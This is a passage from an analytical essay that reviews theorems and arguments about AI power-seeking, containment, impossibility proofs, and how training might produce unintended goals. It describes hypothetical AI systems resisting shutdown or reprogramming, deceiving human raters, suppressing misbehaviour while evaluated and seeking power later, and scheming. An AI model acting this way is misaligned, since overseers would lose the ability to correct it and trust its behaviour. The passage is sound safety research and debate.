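Thorstad first objects that even a perfect proof of shutdown avoidance would establish the wrong premise. An argument for takeover uses shutdown avoidance at a late stage, to explain why people could not switch off a system that was already trying to disempower them. Shutdown avoidance does not explain why the system would try, or why it would pursue power as far as the catastrophic version of instrumental convergence requires. The technical meaning of POWER doesn't explain this either, because an agent could equally well want to be in the best position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Turner and colleagues' examples include a robot that tends not to break a vase, because breaking it would reduce the robot's options.

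Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else, and their model can't settle this because it has one agent and no people. Thorstad is right about this gap, but it may be narrower than he suggests. A system that reliably stopped people from switching it off would already have taken an important decision away from them. Whether it would have to take away other decisions depends on what it had to do to prevent a shutdown.

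Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an earlier model in 2015 that deals with resources directly. Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's condition. At each step, the agent can move resources between regions. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that recovers at least the resources it puts into a region, and sometimes more. If the agent is indifferent to a region, taking a cheap lunch there doesn't lower its utility. If the extra resources would also raise its utility elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts something from the region. This holds even if the agent cares about the region, as long as the utility gained elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

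Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 1 in any region, which leaves a useless disordered bit and gives the agent one unit of energy. It can then use that energy to turn a 0 into a 1 anywhere. Suppose the agent values each 1 at 1 point in the region where people live and at 3 points elsewhere. It loses 1 point by burning a 1 in the people's region and gains 3 by using the energy elsewhere, so it keeps doing this as long as there are 0s elsewhere to convert. If the values are reversed, it burns 1s elsewhere and uses the energy to create 1s in the people's region.

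The agent's treatment of people therefore depends on the values that the modeller gives it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares still expect a bad result for people, arguing that human preferences are complicated and that the agent pushes the universe to an extreme. Thorstad replies that these claims go beyond their theorems. He also suggests simple remedies, such as multiplying the utility of each action by the probability that humans would judge it not to be catastrophic. This is easy in the model, where the agent maximises whatever function the modeller writes down. Neither the theorems nor the proposed remedy gives any evidence about whether engineers could make a real system follow such a rule.

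### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is that a small change to the environment reverses the conclusion. Suppose the robot's designers replace its off state with a sealed region of nine harmless states, in each of which it counts a different breed of sheep. Once inside, the robot can move freely among these states but can never leave. There are now twelve possible lasting outcomes, nine inside the region and three outside. If the robot's goal comes from an unbiased draw, the probability that its preferred outcome is inside is 9/12, or 3/4. The reasoning that implied the robot would probably resist shutdown now implies, with the same probability, that it will enter the sealed region and stay there.

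Thorstad calls such a region Dreamland and thinks it leaves a defender of the theorems with two poor choices. The defender can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, but then people could remove the threat by telling AI systems about Dreamland. Or the defender can reply that an intelligent agent would notice that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but a defender who makes it gives up the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

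Dreamland is not very promising as a safety measure, because a machine whose goal is to make paperclips in the outside world has no use for nine breeds of sheep. But that is a fact about paperclip goals, and the theorem includes no facts about which goals are likely. To get from the count to a prediction, a defender has to add a premise about which differences between states an agent's goal would track. One plausible premise is that people train AI systems to do things in the world, and a system that is running can affect the world in more ways than one that is off. With this premise, though, the argument is close to the informal one about the coffee machine, and counting adds little.

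The count of futures also depends on how the states are described, even when the agent's real situation is the same. If each state includes a complete log of every action the agent has attempted, even after it has lost all influence, every state can lead to the same number of futures. An unbiased draw then gives all states the same POWER.

### Whether training resembles a random draw

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, so facts about permuted goals are weak evidence about what any actual agent will do. He uses himself as an example. Faced with an old lady at a crossing, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it is implausible that he could easily have turned out that way. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added, helping her comes out best in only six of the 24 permutations, the same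 proportion in which the robot shuts down, but the longer list of possible crimes does not make him more likely to commit one.

This shows that the number of permutations need not reflect how likely they are to arise. The comparison is less reassuring about AI systems, because we know much less about how training shapes the goals of a system more capable than its trainers than about how human upbringing turns out. A defender of the theorems would have to show that training leaves the choice of goal open enough for the number of permutations to matter.

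*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the "training-compatible goal set" as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, in the game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour was equally consistent with the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

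Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that a trained agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Shutdown gives its reward once, whereas the agent can visit some other states repeatedly and collect their rewards each time. Any goal that makes shutdown the best choice must therefore give it a higher reward than any of these repeatable states. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of a repeatable state produces a goal that favours carrying on. The new goal is still compatible with training, because the swap affects only states that the agent never visited in training. With n suitable repeatable states, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n different goals that don't. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 75 per cent with three such states and 99 per cent with 99.

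Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions:

- the agent learns a goal during training;
- this goal is a random choice from the training-compatible set;
- the numbers of states and actions are finite;
- no state has a negative reward;
- the agent gives enough weight to the future;
- the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

The theorem depends mostly on the second and last of these assumptions. Training restricts the rewards only for states that the agent visited, and by assumption none of those states matters any more, so training has no effect on the choice that the theorem is about. The result is therefore another random draw, which is what Thorstad disputes. CoinRun itself suggests that learning doesn't work like this. On unfamiliar levels, the agent carried over one simple feature of its training, going to the end, which was the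 wrong feature but not an arbitrary one.

The two models also treat shutdown differently. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent stays in the off state and keeps receiving its reward, so a goal can make being off as valuable as anything else. Krakovna and Kramar's agent receives the reward for being off only once, which puts shutdown at a disadvantage from the start. Neither treatment is obviously right, since it is unclear what reward a switched-off machine should count as receiving.

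Another extension, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It covers a wide range of decision procedures, including random choice and choices informed by learning. Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure "retargetable" if changing its parameters, such as the rewards, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another, and they prove that this is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies. They think retargetable training procedures may eventually produce real agents that seek power over humans. The result answers the objection that no real system is optimal, but it still concerns what happens under most parameter settings, and engineers don't pick settings at random.

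Turner now considers the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about AI alignment, and regards his earlier defence of it as a serious error. One of his reasons is that reward in training is a signal that adjusts a system, and the system may not learn to pursue it. He still thinks the theorems are informative about goals that an agent represents internally and uses in planning. One defence of studying optimal policies is that some training algorithms provably converge on them. But convergence is guaranteed only in the long run, and an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be too complex to compute.

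### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supposes that a rational agent's basic desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, with no designer pushing them in a particular direction. He asks whether rationality alone would then make some kinds of choice more likely than others. Thorstad reports that Gallow finds three such biases: the agent tends to keep its options open, to preserve its current desires, and to leave less of the future to chance.

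The third bias is the least obvious, but a small calculation illustrates it. An agent can press one of three buttons. The first two each lead to a fixed outcome, and the third leads to one of two further outcomes, decided by a coin toss. Let the value of each of the four outcomes be an independent random number between 0 and 1. Without any bias, each button would be the best choice a third of the time. The third button is best only 7/24 of the time, or about 29 per cent, because its expected value is an average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single random number. The average is also less likely to be very low, so the third button is less often the worst too. The bias is slight, and it disappears if there is only one fixed outcome to compare with the coin toss.

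None of the three biases amounts to a drive to dominate. Thorstad relays two of Gallow's reasons for doubting that even the bias toward keeping options open does. First, disempowering humans might close off options, since it would leave the agent with fewer other agents to interact with. Second, an agent can tend to choose actions that preserve its options without tending to make those options as secure as possible.

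The bias towards preserving desires matters more for safety, because it supports the claim that the coffee machine would resist reprogramming. But an agent could resist correction without trying to take over. An argument for takeover also requires that the agent want something that conflicts seriously with what people want, and Gallow finds that very little follows about an agent's conduct without more specific assumptions about its desires.

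### Four definitions of power

Some definitions of "power" make it trivial that agents would want it. Gallow remarks that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then it is obviously useful, which makes the claim uninteresting. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to find definitions that don't depend on the agent's particular ends but still support predictions.

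Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that lead to final outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a "lottery", a set of probabilities for those outcomes, such as 70 per cent for one and 30 per cent for another. The agent maximises expected utility, and its goals are generated randomly in a way that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences, and does not leave the agent indifferent to everything. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

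He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose one option gives more power than another. Convergence is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the other, strict if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful option, and absolute if the agent chooses that option with probability 1. The strength depends on how one defines "a wider range".

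| When option A gives more power than option B | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: A offers every lottery that B offers, and at least one more. | Strict |
| Interiority: A's range of lotteries extends beyond B's in every direction. | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion: A would include B's lotteries, and more, if one relabelled the outcomes. | Weak |
| Permuted interiority: A's range would extend beyond B's in every direction if one relabelled the outcomes. | Strict |

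The first definition covers survival, with some idealisation. A dead agent has only one lottery available, which is whatever happens without it, and a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. The second definition covers all-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power, if they make an agent better at achieving any outcome it might choose. The agent's range of options then widens in every direction, so it includes something slightly better than the previous best, however strange the agent's goal.

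Tarsney uses an example with three outcomes to show why the third definition gives only weak convergence. Going up leads to the outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the lottery for going up into the first of these, so going down offers more power under this definition. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will go up, and one with the opposite preference will go down. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so the extra lottery doesn't make it more likely to go down.

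The first two definitions give stronger results, but they rarely apply. Almost every real choice rules something out, so one option seldom includes everything that another offers. Tarsney compares these definitions to other idealisations, such as free information, which is useful to study even though information is never quite free.

### When options cannot be ranked

A more useful result would be a scale of power that could rank any two options and predict which one a random agent would be more likely to choose. Tarsney proves that no such scale exists, even for weak convergence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second option lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

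An agent that is easy to please values nine of the outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It prefers to rule out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1, over raising the probability of a good one, which gives it 11/12. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It prefers to raise the probability of the good outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1/4, over ruling out a bad one, which gives it 1/9. Both kinds of goal are compatible with total ignorance about which outcome is best. So we can't say which option gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, until we know something about the process that produces the agent's goals.

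This limits predictions most when every option involves trade-offs. Tarsney argues that it matters much less if an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, enough to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Any agent that maximises expected utility would value that power almost as much as its best possible outcome, whatever its goal, and some agents would take large risks to get it.

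The risk an agent should accept to gain power depends on its prospects without it. Suppose it cares about only one outcome, and near-absolute power would give it a 99 per cent chance of achieving that outcome. If its chance without seeking power is 60 per cent, it should be willing to accept a risk of complete failure of up to about 39 per cent. If its chance is already 98 per cent, it should accept a risk of only about 1 per cent. Tarsney therefore adds that agents may not be tempted to seek power if their prospects are already very good or if seeking it has large downsides. He thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for near-absolute power.

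Tarsney's argument still assumes that the agent has no aversion to seizing power as such. He notes that a strong enough aversion would defeat any claim of absolute convergence. He suggests that in a state of complete ignorance, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power. But developers who train systems to respect human control are trying to make an aversion much more likely.

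Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings, but would each defer if anyone asked for something else, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another, so a result about power is most informative about disempowerment when the agent's goals already conflict with people's.

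### What the theorems contribute to inevitability

If designers had no influence over the goals of a highly capable planner, the theorems would give them some reason to expect it to resist shutdown, provided that the states counted as distinct really differed. The theorems do not by themselves justify expecting takeover by default, because takeover also requires conflict with people and the ability to win.

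The theorems do not show that takeover is certain. When the robot's goal is drawn at random, a quarter of the possible goals still favour shutdown. In Krakovna and Kramar's model the exceptions may be one in a hundred, or fewer if there are more states to revisit, but rare exceptions are not necessarily hard to find by training. Under Tarsney's absolute convergence, the agent chooses the more powerful option with probability 1, but only when that option extends the agent's range in every direction and the agent has no objection to power itself. Even then, it does not follow that anyone loses control.

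The theorems are weak as proofs of inevitability, but that does not make the danger negligible. Tarsney says that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. A proof of inevitability would have to rule out the exceptions, for instance by showing that no method could produce a safe system or that people could never verify they had one.

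## Proofs that control or alignment is impossible

Some researchers claim to have proved that control or alignment is impossible. In the best-known case, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used a 1930s result about the limits of computation to argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their paper passed peer review at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

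### The halting problem

Some computer programs eventually stop, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. For some programs, nobody knows which will happen. Mathematicians don't know whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so they can't say whether a program that searches for an exception would ever stop.

The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can take any program and its input and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will stop. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no such procedure exists. If one did, somebody could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. The contrary program then runs for ever if the answer is yes, and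 stops if the answer is no. When the contrary program is given its own text, the procedure's answer is therefore wrong in either case.

Computer scientists call a question like this undecidable, meaning that no single procedure gets every case right, although many individual cases are easy. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs compute, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, no general procedure can tell whether a program accepts exactly one password. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, or about whether a program stops within 1,000 steps, which anyone can find out by running it for that long.

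### From halting to harm

The proof, which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) had already circulated as a preprint, turns the halting problem into a question about harm:

1. Suppose there is a checker that takes any program and input and always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and input I, and ask whether T stops on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I in isolation, so that this part cannot hurt anybody, and then runs a routine that harms people.
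4. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to cause harm. If T never stops, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful routine.
5. Give HaltHarm to the checker, without running it. The checker's answer about harm is also the answer to whether T stops.
6. This works for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. No such checker can exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any other program, that the state of the world could supply it with any program and input, and that it can carry out at least one harmful operation in finite time. Under their strict definition of containment, a control strategy must stop the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise.

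Under this definition, a strategy that blocks harmless actions does not count as containment, even if it protects everybody. The theorem does not rule out an overseer that permits only actions it can prove harmless, though such an overseer would sometimes refuse harmless actions and might make the machine much less useful.

The assumption about simulating other programs is also easy to meet. An ordinary computer with enough memory meets it, and so does a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber, according to a remark by Turing that Alfonseca and colleagues quote. Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca compared machines of human-level intelligence with people and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Presumably nobody can, but that does not mean every person will seize power.

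Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that launching a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, and that people use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because machine learning makes a system's later behaviour harder to predict. This worry is reasonable, but it comes from a judgement about superintelligence and machine learning rather than from the theorem, which applies equally to the phone.

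### Checking any program and building a checkable one

Suppose an engineer changes HaltHarm so that it runs T for at most 1,000 steps, then runs the harmful routine if T has stopped and quits if it hasn't. A checker can now find out which will happen by running T in isolation for 1,000 steps. The general problem is still undecidable, but this program can be checked because the engineer designed it to be.

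Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program meets a specification, relies on restrictions of this kind. Alfonseca and colleagues mention its use in train scheduling but think it can't help with superintelligence. They expect a superintelligent machine to have powerful sensors, take the state of the world as its input and use a general-purpose programming language, because people would want it to work on problems such as epidemics and climate change.

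But a general-purpose language can express simple programs as well as intractable ones, and the builder chooses which to write. A more serious obstacle is that "harms people" is far harder to specify than a limit on steps. Developers also don't arrange the numbers inside current AI systems to make them easy to check. Whether people could build very capable systems that are easier to check depends on the available designs, and computability theory does not settle it.

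Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver puzzle to show how hard it can be to predict even tiny programs. Among simple machines of a given size that eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks on its tape. In 2016 the record for machines with five working states was 4,098 marks, after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had worked out how about 40 machines of that size behave. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2024, though, contributors to the online Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining five-state machines and proved that the record could not be beaten. It took decades to understand machines that fit on one line of text, which supports Alfonseca and colleagues' point about difficulty. But the 2024 proof also shows that people can sometimes prove things about particular programs when no general method exists.

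### From universality to misalignment

In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that full alignment is impossible and misalignment therefore inevitable. *PNAS Nexus* published a peer-reviewed revision of the preprint in April 2026.

Their main assumption is that any artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, must be computationally universal, or able in principle to run any program. They combine this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system expressive enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They infer that a universal AI system will encounter such statements, will have to rely on rules of thumb or outside data, and may therefore behave unpredictably. They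 also infer that any system of rules people impose on it will be incomplete, as will any system that supervises those rules.

In the supplement to the published paper, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues add a proof much like the one about HaltHarm. They imagine an AI agent that simulates another program. If that program stops, the agent's outputs settle to a constant value, and if it doesn't, they keep changing. No general procedure can therefore tell whether an agent's outputs will settle. They then assert that steering an AI system is impossible "for exactly the same reason".

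This last step is a mistake. People can stop a program by setting a timer or cutting the power, even though no general method can predict whether any given program will stop on its own. Settling down is also different from alignment, since a system's outputs could settle on something terrible or keep varying harmlessly. An AI system's inability to prove a statement doesn't mean it will do anything dangerous.

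Being unpredictable does not make a system hostile either. Someone playing against a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can be sure they will be legal, because the software around it accepts no others. The theorems at most rule out a guarantee that covers everything a universal system might do. Falling short of that guarantee is misalignment only in a very broad sense, which includes trivial errors as well as attempts to dominate people.

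Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues do not infer that AI systems will take over. In the published version, they write that AI is "unlikely to develop autonomous intent" to align with humanity or harm it, and that the main risk is misuse by people. They propose using many AI systems with different, partly overlapping goals, so that none can dominate and some can help people restrain others. They argue that the probability of all the systems becoming harmful together falls exponentially as the number of systems grows.

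If each of three systems has an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all three do is 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is about 27 per cent. The arrangement protects people only if the remaining systems are willing and able to stop the harmful one, as in Andrew's reply to Warwick about loyal machines. The systems' failures also may not be independent. The preprint suggests that similarities among current models could come from shared biases in their training data.

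To test the idea, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran ten ethical debates, some among commercial chatbots with a human provocateur and others among open models, two of which they told to be provocative. They analysed 1,029 comments. The open models' comments fell into more than twelve clusters of meaning, compared with at most five for the commercial ones. In its summary, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), King's College London says that the commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions, but that the same rigidity made them harder to correct if they were already off course. The experiment measured how varied the models' opinions were, which is very weak evidence that one AI system could prevent another from taking power.

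### Five "pillars of impossibility"

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that making AI safe through machine learning is a logical contradiction. Yao reasons that people use machine learning when they can't list all the rules for a task, but that teaching a system to be safe requires examples covering every rule, which people couldn't produce without the list. This assumes that the examples must be complete. People can often recognise a harmful action without having listed every harmful action in advance, and learning systems generalise from incomplete examples, although sometimes badly. The paper is a preprint, so it may not have been peer reviewed, and Yao describes a computer check of the core theorems as still in progress.

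Yao supports the argument with five mathematical "pillars". In them, Yao assumes a system flexible enough to follow any yes-or-no rule on a large finite set of inputs, and counts it as safe only if it would avoid catastrophic harm on every possible input, the stricter of Carlsmith's two standards. Yao also assumes that risk never falls as alignment error rises, and that the error society will tolerate shrinks towards zero as capability grows.

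The first pillar is that safe policies have "measure zero", meaning that they take up no volume in the space of all possible policies. A number picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 0.5, but anyone can choose 0.5 on purpose. Neural networks whose final layer is all zeros also have measure zero among all networks, and an engineer can make one by setting those weights to zero. Measure zero would be a serious obstacle if developers picked systems at random, the same assumption that was a problem for the power-seeking theorems. Training is a deliberate search, though it may not be good enough to find a safe system.

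The result can fail if a small amount of error is allowed. Suppose a perfectly safe network exists, and slight changes to it would make it unsafe on only a tiny fraction of inputs. All networks close enough to it are then within the permitted error, and together they have nonzero volume. Yao maintains that the impossibility results carry over to small errors under general conditions, but this one would not in this case.

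The second pillar is that verifying safety is coNP-complete. A single harmful input proves that a system is unsafe, but proving that it is safe may require showing that every possible input is harmless. A system that takes 100 yes-or-no values has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible inputs. A coNP-complete problem is as hard as any in a large class of problems, and nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved this. Unlike the halting problem, a coNP-complete problem can always be solved given enough time. The difficulty also concerns the worst cases, and, as Yao acknowledges, engineers have successfully verified hardware and software for decades.

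The other three pillars are that training would need abundant examples of rare disasters, that the rules of safety contain more information than any feasible network can store, and that training for capability generally works against safety. The scarcity of examples is a real problem for learning from experience alone, but developers can simulate disasters they can't observe. The claim about storage is hard to reconcile with Yao's remark elsewhere in the preprint that safety is "a highly compressible concept".

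### Failures everywhere

In a second preprint, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), Yao argues that catastrophic failures are unavoidable in any useful neural network. A universal approximator is a type of network that, if large enough, can imitate any continuous function as closely as desired. Yao claims that in almost all sufficiently complex networks, failures are dense, meaning that every input has a failure arbitrarily close to it.

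"Catastrophic" here refers to an abrupt change in a network's output, which need not harm anybody. Many networks divide their possible inputs into regions, and Yao treats the boundaries between these regions as where catastrophes happen. But the output of these networks changes slope at a boundary without jumping. The simplest example gives 0 for any negative input and returns any positive input unchanged, so moving the input from −0.001 to 0.001 raises the output by only 0.001.

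For networks in general, Yao relies on a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney. Whitney showed that the typical singularities of smooth maps of the plane lie along curves and at isolated points, which leaves most of the plane free of them. Yao also infers too much from the fact that universal approximators can imitate wildly unstable functions, since they can equally well imitate a function that never changes.

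Yao's best evidence is the experimental finding that researchers can often make a network completely misclassify an image by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Such errors could be deadly in a vehicle or a weapon. They are still far from takeover, which would require a system to pursue a plan competently over a long period. Instability throughout the system's behaviour would tend to disrupt that plan too.

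### The general test that nobody can build

A defender of these results can give up the claim that alignment is impossible and still conclude that no general test can correctly determine, for every AI system, whether it is dangerous. A government therefore could not make AI safe by requiring every system to pass such a test. Faster computers or a more intelligent examiner would not change this, because even a superintelligence could not solve the halting problem.

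The hard cases may also matter more for advanced AI than for ordinary software. Unlike a faulty phone app, an AI system that wanted to pass inspection might make its own behaviour difficult to analyse. Cases that are rare among programs in general could then be common among the systems people most need to check. This argument assumes something about what the system wants, which theorems about computation can't establish.

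A failed proof of impossibility doesn't show that control is possible, either. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* draws on several fields to argue that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, and points out that nobody has formally proved that people can control it. Without a general test, developers have to build systems that are easier to check, or rely on evidence that falls short of proof. Yao similarly concludes that people must limit what AI can do, accept some risk they can't eliminate, or invent new approaches to safety.

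## Arguments from how AI systems are built

Developers train AI systems by particular methods rather than drawing them at random from a mathematical space. A more direct argument for takeover starts from those methods. Its premises are that present training tends to produce agents with goals nobody intended, and that a sufficiently capable agent with such goals would seize power.

### How developers make a frontier model

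A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Developers make one in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, they train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent repeatedly changes the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The resulting network can continue a recipe or a villain's speech because its training text contained examples of both.

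The second stage turns this predictor into an assistant, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a numerical score called a reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some rewards are computed automatically, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. Others are based on people's ratings of the model's answers, usually through a second network trained to predict those ratings. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) assume that developers will build human-level AI by this combination of pretraining and human feedback.

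Developers choose the training data and the rewards, but they do not write goals into the network. If the model ends up with goals, it has learned them, and they may differ from those its developers intended.

### Two routes to unintended goals

The first route is reward misspecification, in which the reward fails to match what the designers want. Ngo and colleagues give an example from 2017, when researchers used human ratings to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball instead, because the raters thought it was holding the ball and rewarded it.

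The second route, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when every reward is correct. In a 2022 experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. In tests with more keys than boxes, the agent still acted competently but pursued the wrong goal, collecting keys it had no use for.

Both examples are old and involve very simple systems. They show how unintended goals can arise, but not how far a modern system's goals would depart from what its developers intended.

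Ngo and colleagues point out that greater capability doesn't necessarily correct a wrong goal. A planner might have one component that predicts the results of its actions and another that scores those results. Better predictions would help it avoid blunders, but if the scoring is biased, they would also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong results.

### The case for takeover by default

Ngo and colleagues' argument from stray goals to takeover also relies on situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing actions. A model with this ability could predict what its supervisors want to see and which faults they would miss. Ngo and colleagues tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on questions about topics such as its own architecture and training, and it answered 85 per cent correctly.

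Supervisors who penalise the misbehaviour they catch may be training the model to misbehave where they can't see it. This can happen even if the model has no malice, or no mind at all. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which digital organisms, small self-copying programs, evolved to detect when researchers were evaluating them. The programs suppressed an unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards. A model that had learned broad goals of its own could pass its tests in a similar way, then seek power once people relied on it, because power would help it achieve those goals. Ngo and colleagues say this could happen if people don't make a substantial effort to prevent it.

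Ajeya Cotra makes a stronger claim, which is also the title of her essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She considers a model that developers train with human feedback on a wide variety of difficult tasks. Human raters make mistakes, so a model that understands them can sometimes score higher by deceiving them than by being honest. Training would favour the deception whenever it worked. Once many copies of the model were doing important work, they might score even higher by taking control from the people who rate them. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, also calls disaster likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems. Both claims assume no specific countermeasures, so neither implies that countermeasures would fail.

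Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to ...?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer bright colours, smooth arm movements or looks of approval, and most likely a mixture of many such things. All of these preferences would get the barn painted in training, but they would lead to different behaviour in a much more intelligent system with many more options.

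The main evidence Yudkowsky and Soares give is an analogy with evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce, yet most humans don't want as many descendants as possible. Few people, for example, are eager to donate to sperm and egg banks. In an informal online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares asked whether people would pay a dollar for a million children to be born, each with one of their chromosomes, which is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children. About 49 per cent of more than 1,500 respondents declined. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the offer came from a "shady superbeing".

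The analogy with evolution shows that an optimising process can produce motives that differ from what it selects for. It is poor evidence about how large that difference will be in AI systems, because evolution could not inspect its products, anticipate new environments or revise its methods when a trait turned out badly. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, objects more generally that the book's thesis about alien preferences isn't based on evidence and offers no theory that data could refute.

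In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the observation that current models are mostly helpful. They argue that a model that wants to be helpful and one with stranger motives that happen to produce helpful behaviour would act alike in ordinary use, so they look at unusual cases, where they find worrying behaviour. They are right that ordinary good behaviour fits both hypotheses, but it favours the first if most strange motives would have shown up by now. Much of the dispute is about how many such motives could stay hidden.

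### Counting the goals that fit the training

The barn example relies on a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives another: a superintelligence could have any of a vast range of goals, and only a tiny part of that range is compatible with human survival. Carlsmith applied this reasoning to training in *Scheming AIs*, which came after his report with the six premises. He defines a schemer as a model that behaves well in training to gain power later for some other purpose. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, but a model that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore "more" schemers among the models that score well, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

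Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version more convincing. It concludes only that scheming deserves substantial probability, because there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and no known reason why training would avoid them all.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits, using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of such numbers, so the examples leave 99,999,008 sums open. Each sum has 19,999 possible answers, so almost every way of filling in the rest gets nearly all of them wrong. A function drawn at random from those that fit the examples would therefore fail on new sums, but real networks learned to handle them.

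Belrose and Pope cite researchers who deliberately produced networks that memorise their training examples and fail elsewhere, by rewarding poor performance on data outside the training set. These networks were often numerically close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Training avoided them because it favours some solutions over others, and Belrose and Pope conclude that nobody can infer what training will produce by counting what it could produce. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

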